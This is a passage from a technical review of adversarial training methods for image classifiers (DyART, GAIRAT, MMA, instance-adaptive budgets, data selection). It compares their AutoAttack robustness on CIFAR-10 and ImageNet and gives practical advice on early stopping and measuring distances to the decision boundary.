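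The loss falls more steeply at short distances, so the most fragile images should have the most influence. FAB is too slow for training, so DyART replaces the highest score among the other classes with a smoothed maximum, as MMA's search does. This needs only one gradient per step, and the distance to the smoothed boundary is a lower bound on the distance to the real one. DyART starts with ten epochs of standard training because the distance to the smoothed boundary is defined only for images on the correct side of it.

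On the network with standard training, the share of negative speeds among images closer than 4/255 to the decision boundary was 15.3% after a DyART update and 29.2% after an ordinary adversarial update. This comparison directly tests what DyART is meant to do, although it again covers a single batch.

### Weighting images by the number of attack steps

GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training) keeps a fixed ε but gives fragile images more weight in the loss. It measures fragility by the number of PGD steps needed to change the label, which requires no extra computation because training already runs PGD.

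The number of steps is a crude substitute for distance. With Xu and colleagues' settings, each step is 0.007 long, or about 1.8/255, so PGD can reach the edge of an 8/255 budget in five of its ten steps. Later steps only search within the same budget. Images that never change label all get the same count, whether they lie 9/255 or 30/255 from the boundary. The count can also rank images in the wrong order. If PGD finds a boundary point at 3/255 in two steps for one image, and one at 2/255 in seven steps for another, the second image is more fragile but gets less weight. Xu and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2021), who found that the count is often a poor measure of robustness.

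### How the gains held up under AutoAttack

Xu and colleagues trained a large convolutional network (WideResNet-28-10) on CIFAR-10 with each method and tested it with AutoAttack at several ℓ∞ budgets. For every method, they used early stopping and averaged the weights over training.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, fixed ε | 85.7% | 79.1% | 53.2% | 16.1% |
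| TRADES, fixed ε | 82.9% | 77.7% | 54.3% | 21.6% |
| MMA | 83.2% | 74.2% | 44.0% | 13.8% |
| GAIRAT | 86.6% | 76.7% | 38.2% | 7.6% |
| DyART, α = 3 | 85.6% | 79.2% | 54.7% | 20.8% |
| DyART, α = 0 | 85.1% | 78.7% | 54.8% | 21.6% |

MMA did worse than ordinary adversarial training at every budget, whereas Ding and colleagues had reported that it had higher robust accuracy on average over a range of budgets. GAIRAT had the highest ordinary accuracy of the eight methods in the full comparison and the lowest robust accuracy at 8/255. MAIL, which weights images by logit margin, reached 50.1% at 8/255 when combined with TRADES, four points lower than TRADES alone.

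These results come from a group that developed a competing method and may have tuned it more carefully. But the deficits at 8/255 are large, 9 points for MMA and 15 for GAIRAT, and both methods also trailed by about eight points in a second set of runs with group normalisation.

DyART's gain in robustness is small. At 8/255, it is 1.5 points better than ordinary adversarial training and 0.4 points better than TRADES. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it reached 18.0% at 8/255, compared with 16.5% for adversarial training. Each DyART update takes about 2.2 times as long as an update in ordinary adversarial training (1,171 milliseconds against 531 on a ResNet-18).

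There is only weak evidence that favouring fragile images causes this gain. With α = 0, every image closer than r₀ has the same weight, and robust accuracy at 8/255 was just as high. Even α = 3 hardly favours fragile images, because the weight falls only from 1 at the boundary to 0.83 at r₀, which is 16/255. With α = 8, it falls to 0.61. Compared with α = 0, this setting raised robust accuracy at 2/255 by 1.2 points and lowered it at 16/255 by 1.5. Giving more weight to short distances therefore seems to improve robustness to small perturbations and reduce it for large ones. The benefit at 8/255 may come from training at the boundary with the right scale factor, from the limit r₀, or from both.

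### A separate budget for each image

In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) keep the standard loss but adjust ε for each image. They argue that a fixed ε can be too large for some images. For example, a perturbation of 8/255 can make one CIFAR-10 picture of a bird look like a deer, so a network that still labels the perturbed image a bird will misclassify similar deer.

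After a warm-up with the same ε for all images (usually ten epochs on CIFAR-10), the method stores a budget for each image and updates it once per epoch:

1. Run PGD at the stored budget plus a small increment. If the network still classifies the image correctly, choose the larger budget.
2. Otherwise, run PGD at the stored budget. If the image withstands this, choose the stored budget.
3. Otherwise, choose the stored budget minus the increment.
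4. Move the stored budget part of the way towards the chosen one, and train on a PGD example at the new budget. If the network misclassifies the unperturbed image, train on the image itself.

For example, if the stored budget is 8/255, the increment is 1/255 and the budget moves by one-tenth of the increment, the new budget is 8.1/255, 8/255 or 7.9/255. Each training image's stored budget follows the point at which PGD begins to succeed, so it roughly records the image's distance over the epochs. It lags when the distance changes quickly, and PGD's errors carry over to it.

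On CIFAR-10, the method raised a ResNet-18's ordinary accuracy from 83.2% to 87.3%, while its robust accuracy under 1,000-step PGD at 8/255 fell from 42.4% to 41.2%. For a larger network, ordinary accuracy rose from 86.9% to 91.3% and robust accuracy from 44.8% to 46.5%. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18's ordinary accuracy rose by nearly nine points and its robust accuracy fell by almost three.

The ImageNet results show the trade-off over a range of budgets. The comparison is with a ResNet-50 trained at a fixed budget of 16/255.

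| Training | Ordinary accuracy | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ε | 51.0% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 44.7% | 35.8% |
| Separate budgets | 62.7% | 61.5% | 54.6% | 39.9% | 22.7% |

The curves cross between 8/255 and 12/255, so each method is better over part of the range. These ImageNet attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than reaching any wrong class, so the true robust accuracies are probably lower. Balaji and colleagues tested only with PGD and transferred attacks. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracies for MMA and GAIRAT than first reported, so these results also need to be checked with AutoAttack before anyone relies on them.

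The rule lowers the budget for ambiguous images, but also for clear ones that the network has not yet learned to classify robustly. Many of the images with small budgets looked ambiguous, but with a smaller budget, training no longer pushes the network to become more robust on the others.

### Recent work on choosing images and budgets

Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, use logit margins to save computation. They run PGD on only a quarter of each batch and train on the rest unperturbed. An image's chance of selection is inversely proportional to the absolute value of its margin, so an image with a margin of 0.5 is ten times as likely to be chosen as one with a margin of 5. A badly misclassified image with a margin of −5 is as unlikely to be chosen as a confidently correct one with a margin of 5.

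On CIFAR-10, this gave a robust accuracy of 40.3% at 8/255 under 40-step PGD, compared with 38.0% when every image was perturbed and 30.2% when a random quarter was. The ten-point gain over the random quarter suggests that the choice of images matters. But the baseline is weak, because Rice and colleagues reached 53% at the same ε with a ResNet-18 and early stopping, though under ten-step PGD. The paper lists AutoAttack among its tests but gives no results for it.

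The time saving on CIFAR-10 was also modest. Training took 199 minutes instead of 256, a 22% reduction, although the paper calls the saving nearly twofold. With ten PGD steps, perturbing a quarter of the images should cut the number of passes by about two-thirds, so something else in the program offset most of the expected saving.

Ye and colleagues treat a small logit margin as a sign that the boundary is close, an assumption that holds better for some robust networks than for others. Margins can also be unreliable early in training, so Ye and colleagues choose images at random for the first two epochs.

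*Taming the Long Tail* sets budgets by class, for data in which some classes have far more images than others. A network trained on such data tends to favour the common classes, so the boundary lies too close to the rare ones. The method, RobustLT, uses larger perturbations for rare classes and smaller ones for common classes, which pushes the boundary away from the rare classes. It also varies their size during training to keep the adversarial examples from changing too abruptly between updates. Measuring distances separately for each class would show directly whether the boundary has moved as intended.

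### Using distances while a network trains

A good way to decide when to stop training is to hold out about 1,000 images and keep the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on them at the ε that matters, as Rice and colleagues did. At a robust accuracy near 53%, the 95% interval is about ±3 points. That is precise enough to detect a fall of eight points, but differences of one point between neighbouring checkpoints may be noise.

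If no single ε matters most, one can measure distances on the held-out images and compare whole robustness curves. With 100 attack steps, 1,000 images take 200,000 forward and backward passes in total, less than a fifth of an epoch of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD. If misclassified images count as distance zero, the 5th percentile is often zero and therefore uninformative, because adversarially trained networks often misclassify more than 5% of images. The 25th percentile is a better choice for a network with 85% accuracy.

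During single-step training, it also helps to run PGD on a training batch at least once per epoch. If accuracy under PGD drops suddenly while accuracy under FGSM does not, the remedy is to go back to an earlier checkpoint and use a smaller step or PGD.

Training images that stay close to the boundary at several late checkpoints are worth checking for label errors. The held-out images that lost the most distance after the best checkpoint are also worth listing. If they belong mainly to one class, that class may need more data. If they are spread evenly across classes, stopping training earlier is the simpler fix.

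*When ε is too large for some images.* If two images with different labels are less than 2ε apart, no network can be robust at ε on both. Under ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, this means every pixel differs by less than 16/255. A search for such pairs finds only conflicts within the data set, so it would miss a bird image that a change within ε could make look like a deer. Such cases can be found by attacking an adversarially trained network at the full ε on the images with the shortest distances, then asking people to label the results without seeing the originals. If people choose the new class, a smaller ε is justified for that image. If they still see the original class, the network has misclassified the altered image, and the full ε should be kept.
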